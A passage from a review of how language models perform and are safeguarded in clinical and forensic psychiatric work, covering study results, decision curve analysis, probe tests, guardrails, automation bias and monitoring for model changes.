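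None of the six types covers omissions. In another case, the file stated that tests had found no alcohol or common poisons, which a complete analysis should have used to rule out poisoning. Gemini didn't discuss this result but still received 4 out of 5 for reasoning, because the scoring guide treats such gaps as minor. If the court dispute were about poisoning, the omission could be the most important error in the report.

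The results may also be better than a forensic service could expect. The cases came from a public library, so the models may have been trained on some of the original conclusions. Fu and colleagues chose cases with complete documents, and pathologists had already examined the bodies and recorded their findings. The models did not have to detect missed samples or overlooked injuries.

### Legal capacity in Turkey

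Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, studied recommendations that can lead a court to take away a living person's rights. Turkish courts had referred 234 adults to a hospital board of a forensic doctor, a psychiatrist and a neurologist. The researchers turned each file into a short, anonymous summary without the board's conclusion. Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, they gave the summaries and the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had to choose one of five outcomes for each person.

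| Board's recommendation | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro agreed | ChatGPT-5.2 agreed | Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guardianship for mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of age, disability or illness (Article 408) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| A legal adviser for certain decisions (Article 429) | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
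| No guardianship | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| All, including one case under Article 406 | 234 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 79.5% |

Recommending Article 405 for everyone would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases, so the overall figures are less impressive than they look. The models did well on the clearest outcomes and badly on most of those in between, where a person keeps some control over their life. The paper's text gives a lower agreement range for Article 405 (88% to 94%) than its table does, but only the table's percentages add up to the reported totals.

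Across the three models, 59 of the 81 answers about Article 408 cases were wrong, and most of these recommended Article 405. This would replace a measure that depends on the person's own request with guardianship that does not require one. But the summaries left out whether the person had asked for a guardian, a decisive fact that the hospital did not systematically record. Aydogan and colleagues think that both this omission and the models' emphasis on diagnosis contributed to the errors. The best answer might have been that the file was insufficient, but the prompt did not include that option.

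A safety check on the models' explanations missed most of these errors. Reviewers were supposed to flag a recommendation of Article 405 if the explanation didn't justify it or didn't properly consider a less restrictive measure. They flagged only 4 of 702 outputs. A model can write a reasonable explanation for the wrong measure, so a forensic service should check the recommendation separately from the explanation.

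When the researchers repeated the test a month later, 94% to 97% of the recommendations were the same. This consistency is reassuring, but it also means that the models probably repeated most of their mistakes. Agreement with the board does not prove that an answer was right either, because the court makes the final decision and the study did not compare the models' answers with court rulings.

Two forensic doctors also reviewed 60 of the cases, first without the models' output and later with it. They revised their initial recommendation in 13.3% of cases without the output and 6.7% with it. The output may have helped them decide correctly the first time, or made them less inclined to question their first answer. Practice could also explain part of the drop, since the review with the output always came second.

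### Should a model help form the opinion?

Hudon would let a secure, locally tested model index documents, transcribe interviews, build chronologies and summarise records. He would not let it judge whether someone is telling the truth, decide what caused an event or shape the final opinion. He sums up this position as "AI around the report". He reasons that an expert can check a chronology against the file, while an opinion depends on how someone weighed the evidence.

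Hudon's distinction is useful but less clear in practice. An expert can check every entry in a chronology against its source, but finding a missing entry means reading the rest of the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A summary also affects what the expert notices first. If it leaves out the blood test in the amphetamine example, it influences the expert's opinion even though it doesn't state one. Summaries therefore need as much testing for omissions as any task Hudon considers high-risk.

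The strongest argument for giving models a larger role is that human experts are unreliable too. Hudon accepts this, citing a review that found ten kinds of cognitive bias in forensic psychiatry, including a tendency to favour the side that hired the expert. *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* (Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 79% of forensic mental health professionals in 39 countries were concerned about bias in such evaluations. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* (2026) adds that much of forensic mental health has a weak research base.

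Hudon replies that a fair comparison treats both models and experts as imperfect, and that only experts can explain their reasoning and take responsibility for it in court. This argument would still apply if models became more accurate than experts. Hudon acknowledges that no head-to-head trials have used forensic psychiatric reports, so it is unknown whether models are already more accurate.

Models have done well on some narrower questions. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with New York City's medical examiner to identify overdoses from the reports investigators write soon after a death. Of the 9,263 reports in their data, they set aside 927 for testing. On those, the best system was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for an existing rule-based system that needs experts to extract the facts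 by hand. The new system first copies out the sentences that look like evidence, such as a mention of a syringe, then classifies the death. An expert can check and correct the selection.

However, the copied sentences don't fully explain the system's answer. The same type of model was right only 78.6% of the time when given those sentences alone, so the final answer must also depend on the rest of the report. Three larger models had chosen the sentences used for training, and no expert had labelled which ones counted as evidence. Even so, this is a good use for a model, because officials can later compare its early estimate with the certified cause of death, whereas few answers in forensic psychiatry can be checked later.

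Lieslehto and colleagues used a small language model to study how experts reason. They divided 253 Finnish forensic psychiatric reports into sections and tested how well the model could predict from each section whether the examiners had found the defendant criminally responsible. Apart from the conclusions, the psychiatric assessment was the most predictive section, with an AUC of 0.90. The legal documents, which described the alleged crime, had an AUC of 0.56, close to chance. The model learned to reproduce the examiners' decisions, including any bias in them, and the wording of the assessment may already have reflected the decision, so these results don't show that a model can judge responsibility.

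*FEAT* (Shen and Zhang, 2025) describes a system of several AI agents that analyses causes of death. *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a prototype that assesses the threat of terrorist violence, and cites earlier work in which models coded warning signs as reliably as experts. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study with invented cases, models agreed with one another more than human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because models often share errors. The models also rated offenders as more dangerous than the experts did and often recommended more intensive management.

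### When true cases are rare

Overestimating risk is especially harmful when few people are dangerous. Suppose a forensic service assesses 1,000 people, of whom 20 (2%) would commit serious violence if released. A model flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which makes 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. Its positive predictive value is 18/116, or about 16%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags. An extra interview does little harm compared with months of unnecessary detention. *Decision curve analysis* accounts for this difference by having the decision-maker choose a threshold *t*, the lowest probability of violence at which they would act. The threshold reflects how bad they consider missing a violent person relative to acting unnecessarily. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*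 gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The *net benefit* of using the model is then

TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

where TP is the number of true alarms, FP is the number of false alarms and *n* is the number of people assessed. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. If the service would act at a 10% risk, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9 and the net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098/9, or about +0.007. This is as good as finding seven dangerous people per 1,000 without any false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, the false alarms count for almost four times as much and the net benefit is −0.024. The service would do better to ignore the model.

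The net benefit reaches zero at a threshold of about 16%, the same as the positive predictive value. Acting on the model's flags therefore makes sense only if the service would act on a 16% risk. To be worth using at a threshold of 30%, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 4.3% of the people who are not dangerous.

The same model can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. In the table, the model's error rates are fixed and only the share of people who are dangerous varies.

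| Share who are dangerous | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Positive predictive value | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | +0.007 | −0.024 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | +0.034 | +0.004 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | +0.171 | +0.146 |

*The Contextual Imperative* (2026) calls the drop in positive predictive value at low base rates a "prevalence trap". It calculates that at a base rate of 5%, even high-performing models have a positive predictive value below 30%, which it considers too low for decisions about custody. This problem could arise if a model was tested on high-risk prisoners and a court later used it on everyone who appeared there.

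A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the threshold axis as the decision-maker's preference. For detention, this preference is a moral and legal judgement that a software vendor should not make. A court or legislature can use the curve to see what each threshold would imply, but still has to choose one itself.

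The curve must also include the alternatives to using the model. Aydogan and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5.2 had a positive net benefit for recommending Article 405 at thresholds from 25% to 70%. But the board recommended Article 405 for 65.8% of the people, so recommending it for everyone would also have a positive net benefit at any threshold below 65.8%. The curve should show how much the model adds to that. The language models gave only a category, so the researchers had to derive probabilities from a statistical model fitted to the same cases, which could make their curves look better than curves from new cases would.

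### Scoring the evidence behind each claim

*Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* (Abreu Filho, 2026) proposes a framework for forensic psychiatry that considers both net benefit and whether a particular report rests on sound evidence, which net benefit doesn't show. Under this framework, whether a model-assisted conclusion is fit for use depends on the local base rate, how the jurisdiction weighs the possible harms, and an evidence-integrity score, *Q*, from 0 to 1.

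*Q* comes from a map that links each claim in the report to its evidence, and it has four components. The framework names them as provenance, corroboration, contradiction handling and coverage. For the forensic service, they could become four questions:

- Does each claim point to a document in the file?
- Does a second, independent source support it?
- Does the report mention the evidence against it?
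- Does the report use all the relevant evidence?

If the score is too low, the conclusion doesn't go forward, even if the model has a positive net benefit on average. For questions of cause, Abreu Filho would also use Bayesian networks, which calculate how each piece of evidence changes a probability. The effect of a source would then depend on its integrity.

The framework's demonstrations are illustrative, so they don't show that reports with a high *Q* are more reliable. A single score can hide a decisive omission. Suppose a report omits one of 20 relevant facts and is otherwise perfect. Its coverage is 0.95, and *Q* would be about 0.99 if it were the simple average of the four components. If the missing fact is the blood test in the amphetamine example, the report could mislead the court. The service should list the facts that could reverse the opinion and reject any report that omits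 one, whatever its score.

*From Counting Cells to Reconstructing Death* (2026) proposes a similar map for microscopic evidence. It would link each statement about a death to a region of a slide and record whether other findings support or contradict it. The commentary presents this as an idea for future research, not a validated standard. Maps like these expose invented claims because such claims have no source to link to, but auditors still have to start from the file to find omissions.

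### Tasks and people that nobody has tested

The published tests cover a small part of forensic work. *A case study of forensic psychiatry experts' reports analysis* (Petroni, Alaimo and colleagues, 2025) explored extracting information from finished reports, which is much easier than writing a report. None of the studies described here tested a generative model's opinion on whether a real defendant was criminally responsible or fit to stand trial. None tested whether a model can recognise feigned symptoms, assess a witness's credibility or advise a court on child protection. The comparison of violence risk ratings used invented cases, so the ratings could not be checked against later violence.

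The studies also don't show how models handle the files a forensic service receives. Fu and colleagues used orderly case reports, and Aydogan and colleagues used short summaries written by specialists. A real file may contain thousands of pages, including duplicates, scanned handwriting and statements that witnesses later corrected.

No study reported separate error rates for detained people, ethnic minorities or people who spoke through an interpreter. Aydogan and colleagues found no significant differences by age or sex but could not rule out small ones. Their sample included 45 people with an intellectual disability, but they didn't report how accurate the models were for this group. Only one case concerned Article 406, which covers addiction and reckless spending, so the study can't show how models would assess people with those problems. Similarly, only five of the 78 studies in the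 scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* (2026) compared subgroups that the researchers had chosen in advance.

### A probe set for forensic reports

A forensic service can begin to fill these gaps with its own closed cases. Hudon recommends a local test set that includes conflicting accounts, suspected malingering (faking or exaggerating symptoms for some benefit), intoxication, poor records, culturally complex cases and legally sensitive wording. The probe cases sketched below cover some of these, each with a control that shows whether the model is merely cautious about everything.

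| Probe | What the tester puts in the file | What a good output does | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory witnesses | Two people give different times for a fall | Reports both times with their sources | The witnesses agree |
| Missing record | An index lists a toxicology report that isn't there | Says that it is missing and what this leaves uncertain | The report is present |
| Suspected malingering | Ward observations conflict with the symptoms a person describes | Lists the evidence on both sides | The observations fit the symptoms |
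| Planted false fact | One letter names a drug that all other records contradict | Points out the conflict | All records name the same drug |

For the contradictory witnesses, the tester should also swap the order of the two statements. If the chronology always uses the time from whichever statement comes second, the model is selecting the time by position. Another version should include a witness who corrects an earlier statement. The output should give the corrected time and mention that the account changed, because a lawyer may want to ask why.

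A case file with a missing record tests for invented information as well as omissions. Fu and colleagues give the example of an analysis that discusses toxicology tests the case file doesn't mention. The prompt should allow the model to say that it can't answer, because the Turkish study shows what can happen when a model has to choose without a decisive fact.

Malingering needs the most care, because a false accusation could send a sick person to prison. The tester should count accusations against genuine patients separately from missed malingering. Another pair of files could differ only in whether a prison officer has written "probably faking". The officer's opinion is part of the record and belongs in the summary, but it should not change how the model describes the symptoms. If the service follows Hudon's advice, the output should also leave open whether the person is malingering.

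Planting a false fact in the file works like the planted-detail tests of clinical models, except that the rest of the file contains the evidence against it. The tester can make the probe harder by putting the false fact in an official-looking document and the correct one in handwritten notes.

Two further tests apply to every file. The first removes one fact that could reverse the opinion, much as Lieslehto and colleagues removed single sentences to see which ones changed their model's prediction. In the amphetamine example, if the draft conclusion stays the same without the blood test, the model probably wasn't using that result. The second test runs the same file three times, with a neutral request, one from the prosecution and one from the defence. The wording of the summary may vary, but the decisive facts should be the same each time. If facts that help the defence disappear from the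 prosecution's version more often than facts that help the prosecution disappear from the defence's, the model's summaries are biased towards the prosecution.

Before testing, two experts should read each file and agree on a list of its decisive facts. Graders who don't know which version they are reading can then check every output against that list. If a probe produces no failures across 60 different files, the service could put an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate for similar files. Sixty versions of one file would not support that limit, because they are not independent cases.

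## Guardrails at the point of use

If a forensic service's model fails some of these probes, the service can still use the model but forbid the tasks that went wrong, restrict how the model answers, or have someone check each answer before anyone relies on it. Each of these guardrails stops only some errors.

### Limits on tasks

The simplest guardrail is a list of permitted tasks. Keeping a model from suggesting doses, for example, prevents even the dosing errors that the audit missed. Devanand and colleagues would allow models to be used for drug dosing, ventilator settings, triage and end-of-life decisions only in research or supervised pilots. Staff could use a model to summarise a guideline, but would have to treat the result like advice from a junior colleague. The six specialists reached these limits by discussion and present them as a starting point for research, not as tested rules.

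Limits on a model's use fail when a permitted task produces forbidden output. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's kidney function may get a suggested drug dose in the last line. Devanand and colleagues propose telling the model not to give doses, but models sometimes fail to follow instructions. A program that blocks any dose not already in the patient's record would be more reliable.

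### Tying answers to sources

To prevent invented facts, a product can require a quotation from the transcript for every claim in a note. An ordinary program checks whether the quoted words appear in the transcript. In the warfarin example, the model would have nothing to quote for "No known drug allergies". But the program can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the claim beside it, or detect that the note leaves out the black stools.

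A quotation can also match a record that is itself wrong. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment that added AI-written notes to older hospital records. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into later summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect them. The added notes were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A hospital could label AI-drafted passages in its records and refuse to accept them as the only source for a diagnosis.

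For medical advice, the source can be a library of approved guidelines. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches the library and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. This can correct outdated knowledge, which repeated sampling misses. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrieval system called CORA on skin disease. On questions from case reports published after the models' training, retrieval raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5's from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA found enough evidence.

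Retrieval can also help a model detect invented details. In a urology study reviewed by Heydari and Alavi, a retrieval system declined to answer a question about a made-up disease. It gave better answers than the same model without retrieval in 88.5% of cases, though the study had only 150 questions.

The retrieved passages don't always support the answer. Physicians judged that only 60.6% of CORA's citations supported its answers. CORA's answers were right 92.9% of the time when at least one citation supported them, compared with 65.8% when none did. A deployer should therefore audit the citations as well as the answers.

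### Checking doses and declining to answer

Language models are unreliable at spotting dangerous prescriptions. Heydari and Alavi describe a 2025 test of eight AI systems on pharmacy problems, in which 75% overlooked contraindications (reasons a patient should not take a drug). A conventional program can compare each dose with limits for the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and check each drug against the allergy list. It gives the same result every time, and a pharmacist can inspect its rules.

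If the program takes its inputs from the model's draft and the draft omits a penicillin allergy, the program will approve penicillin. It should therefore take allergies and test results directly from the patient's record. Even then, it can't detect that a patient needs a drug nobody has prescribed.

A system can also decline to answer, or refer the case to a specialist, when its answers disagree or it finds no relevant guideline. This stops some guesses, but consistent errors get through, as they did in the radiology test of semantic entropy. Declining can also make the system much less useful. If CORA had declined whenever it lacked evidence, it would have answered fewer than half of the questions.

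### A second model as reviewer

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of using a model to review clinical notes. Each method scored a correct note and a version of it with one error. The faulty note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

Rewording the instructions or taking votes did not make the reviewers usable for finding omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, because it gave the model something specific to find. But even the best version missed most omissions. It also did poorly when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, such as when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion relied on.

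Wu and colleagues found that models improved another model's medical advice by 2.6 points more on the NOHARM score than they improved their own. Teams of models did not always beat the best single model, and the gain from using a team depended on a strong model as the final reviewer.

A model can also review a clinician's decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with such a tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes a later randomised trial at the same company that measured patient outcomes. It followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.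 After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

This may be partly because clinicians often did not follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts completely, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

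### Reading a finished draft

The last guardrail is usually the doctor or expert who signs the document. In principle, this person can catch any kind of error. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's errors may be harder to catch because they tend to read smoothly, whereas a wrongly transcribed word often looks wrong.

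Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians saw draft replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

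The errors that remain after review may also be the hardest to notice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the drafts they did not use. But subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, made up a larger share of the errors in the used drafts.

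*One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial note-writing products, cites a vendor's comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. This result fits the evidence from planted errors, though the vendor stands to benefit from it and some of the automated reviewer's findings may be false alarms.

If all of the imaginary hospital's 200 severe errors a year were omissions and doctors caught only a third, as in the better results from tests with planted omissions, they would miss about 133. The hospital should therefore test its own doctors with planted errors before it counts their review as a safeguard.

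### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The second form helps explain why omissions are dangerous.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

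Training physicians to use AI does not remove the risk of automation bias with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed up to six cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

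If the errors affected only the three faulty cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. In a hospital where 1% of the advice was wrong, a loss of that size would lower the average score by only 0.3 points. A hospital that tracks average performance would probably never notice the drop, so it has to measure separately how its staff respond to wrong advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, and the light may still be green when all the models make the same error.

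Explanations seem to be a weaker remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to a machine when its answer is hard to check. This is a particular concern for forensic experts, whose files can run to thousands of pages.

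Clinicians can also trust good advice too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on 227 radiologists, most of whom were less accurate than an AI system that read the same chest X-rays. The system's help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its findings too little weight. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

### Harm avoided and harm introduced

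Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study to test whether advice from a recent model helps doctors plan care. In April 2026, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied so that practice would not favour one condition. The same automatic grader that scored the AI systems then scored all 606 plans.

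Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gains were modest, partly because some physicians never used the AI and others left out its good suggestions. Those who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their original plans and the model's. Physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but the two groups may have differed in skill or in the difficulty of their cases.

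The study reports a combined score that rewards appropriate actions and penalises harmful ones. It doesn't count how many severe errors the advice prevented or how many it introduced, so it can't show whether a higher average hides new harm to a few patients.

Chanda and colleagues also counted changes in both directions, but they measured correctness instead of harm. In their study, 46 physicians answered 736 skin disease questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer, which Llama 4 Scout generated. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

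Physicians changed their answers more often, for better and for worse, when at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, the physician adopted its answer 77% of the time with such a citation and 34% without one. When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases with such a citation and 23 of 25 without one. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But a guardrail meant to help physicians check an answer may also make them more willing to accept a wrong one.

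Harm is less common when the advice is rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction, which did not come from a language model, was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 32 readings, pathologists became less accurate after using the AI.

### Forming a judgement first

A doctor can answer before or after seeing the model's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4 between December 2024 and January 2025. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing its opinion and 82% afterwards.

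The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. However, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so adopting its ideas early usually helped. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show which order protects patients better when the model is wrong.

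Answering first shows what the AI changed. In that group, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that records both answers can investigate the cases that got worse. A forensic expert's dated provisional opinion would also let a court see whether the model influenced the final one.

The model must also reach its answer independently. In the trial, physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the software told the model to analyse the case on its own first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it could see them, compared with 3% when it answered first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a clinician's view in what looks like independent analysis. The product should send the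 model only the case, store its answer, and then compare it with the physician's.

One trial in routine care found no sign that doctors copied AI assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot from those of other doctors. But a few copied errors would barely change the notes as a whole, so the result doesn't rule out automation bias.

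### Removing demographic details

A patient's race, sex or insurance can bias a model's answer, but removing such details from the prompt can also remove medically relevant information. Sex, for example, matters when a patient has abdominal pain. Without a child's age, a model may recommend an adult dose. Housing can matter too, because a homeless patient may have nowhere to keep insulin cool.

Identity can also leak through the rest of the text. A mention of a hysterectomy reveals a patient's sex as clearly as a label does, a hostel address suggests homelessness, and dialect alone can change the model's advice.

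In the emergency triage study, removing the name, age and gender nearly eliminated Gemini-3-Flash's flips but not DeepSeek-V3.1's. Gemini's result shows only that it rated almost identical prompts consistently. Both patients could still have received the same wrong rating, so a hospital that removes these details also has to check accuracy.

Evidence for other remedies is limited. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024. Seven tried to reduce bias, and six of these reported success. Three of the seven changed the model itself, which most deployers can't do, and all used models that are now old. In one study, GPT-3.5 showed bias when prompts gave little context, and more detailed prompts reduced it, so removing information from prompts could make bias worse.

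In the newer triage tests, telling models to ignore demographics helped one model and made another much less stable. Further training on triage cases helped one small model. Majority voting reduces random changes but can't remove a consistent bias.

A hospital should instead decide separately for each detail whether to remove it. It could remove insurance from requests about pain relief but keep age and sex, then repeat the counterfactual test. If clinicians can't agree on a detail, the software could run the case with and without it and show the clinician both answers when they differ. This would also produce false alarms. For a decision with an instability floor of 14%, such as hospital admission in the earlier test, the answers would differ for about one patient in seven even if the detail had no effect.

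### What guardrails cost

Reviewing drafts takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, which comes to 15,000 hours for 200,000 notes a year. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafted replies to patients and did not consistently save time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which such drafts could even add work. A hospital under pressure to save time may shorten the review and lose the protection it was counting on.

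Declining to answer can also cause harm. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in more than a third of NOHARM cases. Those cases were selected for their clinical importance, and a referral usually delays care rather than preventing it. An audit should still count unnecessary refusals as errors.

The groups that a model serves worst will tend to get the most referrals. Suppose a chatbot refers 10% of English speakers and 40% of Hausa speakers to a nurse, who replies after two days. Averaged over all users in each group, the wait is 0.2 days for English speakers and 0.8 days for Hausa speakers. If the chatbot would make a severe error in 5% of the referred Hausa cases, referral is safer when the delay causes severe harm in 1% of those cases, but more harmful when it does so in 8%. The hospital should measure referrals and waiting times for each group, and it may need to hire a Hausa-speaking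 nurse before it turns the guardrail on.

### Matching guardrails to tasks

The table draws on the three risk tiers of Devanand and colleagues and on Hudon's limits for forensic psychiatry. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and a deployer may reasonably choose different thresholds. The table puts discharge summaries above the lowest level because omissions in them are hard to notice.

| Task | Guardrails | Audit result required before use |
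|---|---|---|
| 1. Index records and find documents | A link from each entry to its page; a program that confirms every page has an entry | No decisive document missing from the index in 60 closed files |
| 2. Draft notes, summaries and chronologies | Quoted passages; a second model that checks a list of facts; a person who compares the draft with the source | No severe error left after review in 3,000 random documents, or in 300 from each high-risk group; reviewers find at least 90 of 100 planted severe errors |
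| 3. Suggest tests, treatments or lines of inquiry | Approved guidelines; dose and allergy checks; referral when evidence is missing; a clinician or expert who answers first | Fewer severe errors than current practice on the same cases; differences between patient groups within an agreed margin; users keep at least 90 of 100 correct answers when they see wrong advice |
| 4. Set drug doses or triage levels, or form a forensic opinion | Research or supervised pilots only; an expert who reaches an independent opinion | A trial on real cases with fewer severe errors than experts make alone, including in the most exposed groups |

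If an audit finds no errors in 60, 300 or 3,000 independent cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 5%, 1% or 0.1%, respectively. The people who check the documents for the second level should not have reviewed the drafts.

These requirements are hard to meet. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would not have met the standard for the third level, because they kept only 31 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. No model qualifies for forensic psychiatric opinions at the fourth level, since Hudon found no trials that compared models with experts on such reports. A forensic service that writes 2,000 reports a year would struggle to check 3,000 documents for the second level. It could share the audit with other services that use the same product and prompts, or check all 2,000 and accept a slightly higher upper limit.

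## Monitoring after launch and deployers' legal duties

A product that meets these requirements in January may fail them by June, even if nobody at the hospital has changed it. An audit measures one combination of model, prompt, source library and patients, and any of these can change after launch.

### Why an audit expires

Vendors change their models to improve safety or cut costs, often without notice, and they sometimes change them by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and made Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. In three incidents, rogue employees or faulty updates altered the chatbot Grok's system prompt.

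The hospital also changes the product. Someone may reword the prompt to address a complaint, or add a guideline to the library without removing the one it replaces. In the tests on 25 transcripts described earlier, changes to the set-up roughly halved or doubled the number of major omissions.

A change in the patient mix can raise the error rate even if the product stays the same. In the earlier example, 30% of interpreter patients' notes and 0.5% of other patients' notes contain serious mistakes. If a nearby clinic closed and interpreter patients went from 1% to 5% of the total, the overall error rate would rise from 0.8% to 2.0%.

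### Detecting a changed model from its answers

Some vendors let customers request a dated version of a model, but customers have to trust that the label is accurate. They can test statistically for changes using only the model's answers.

Chauvin and colleagues' method relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely next token, so a prompt should produce the same first token every time. But when two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny calculation differences on the vendor's servers decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which one token appears every time.

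To set up the test, the deployer sends very short random prompts three times each and looks for five that give more than one answer. Finding a suitable prompt usually took fewer than 1,500 requests. The deployer then sends each of these five prompts 50 times as a reference. Every later check needs 15 requests, three for each prompt.

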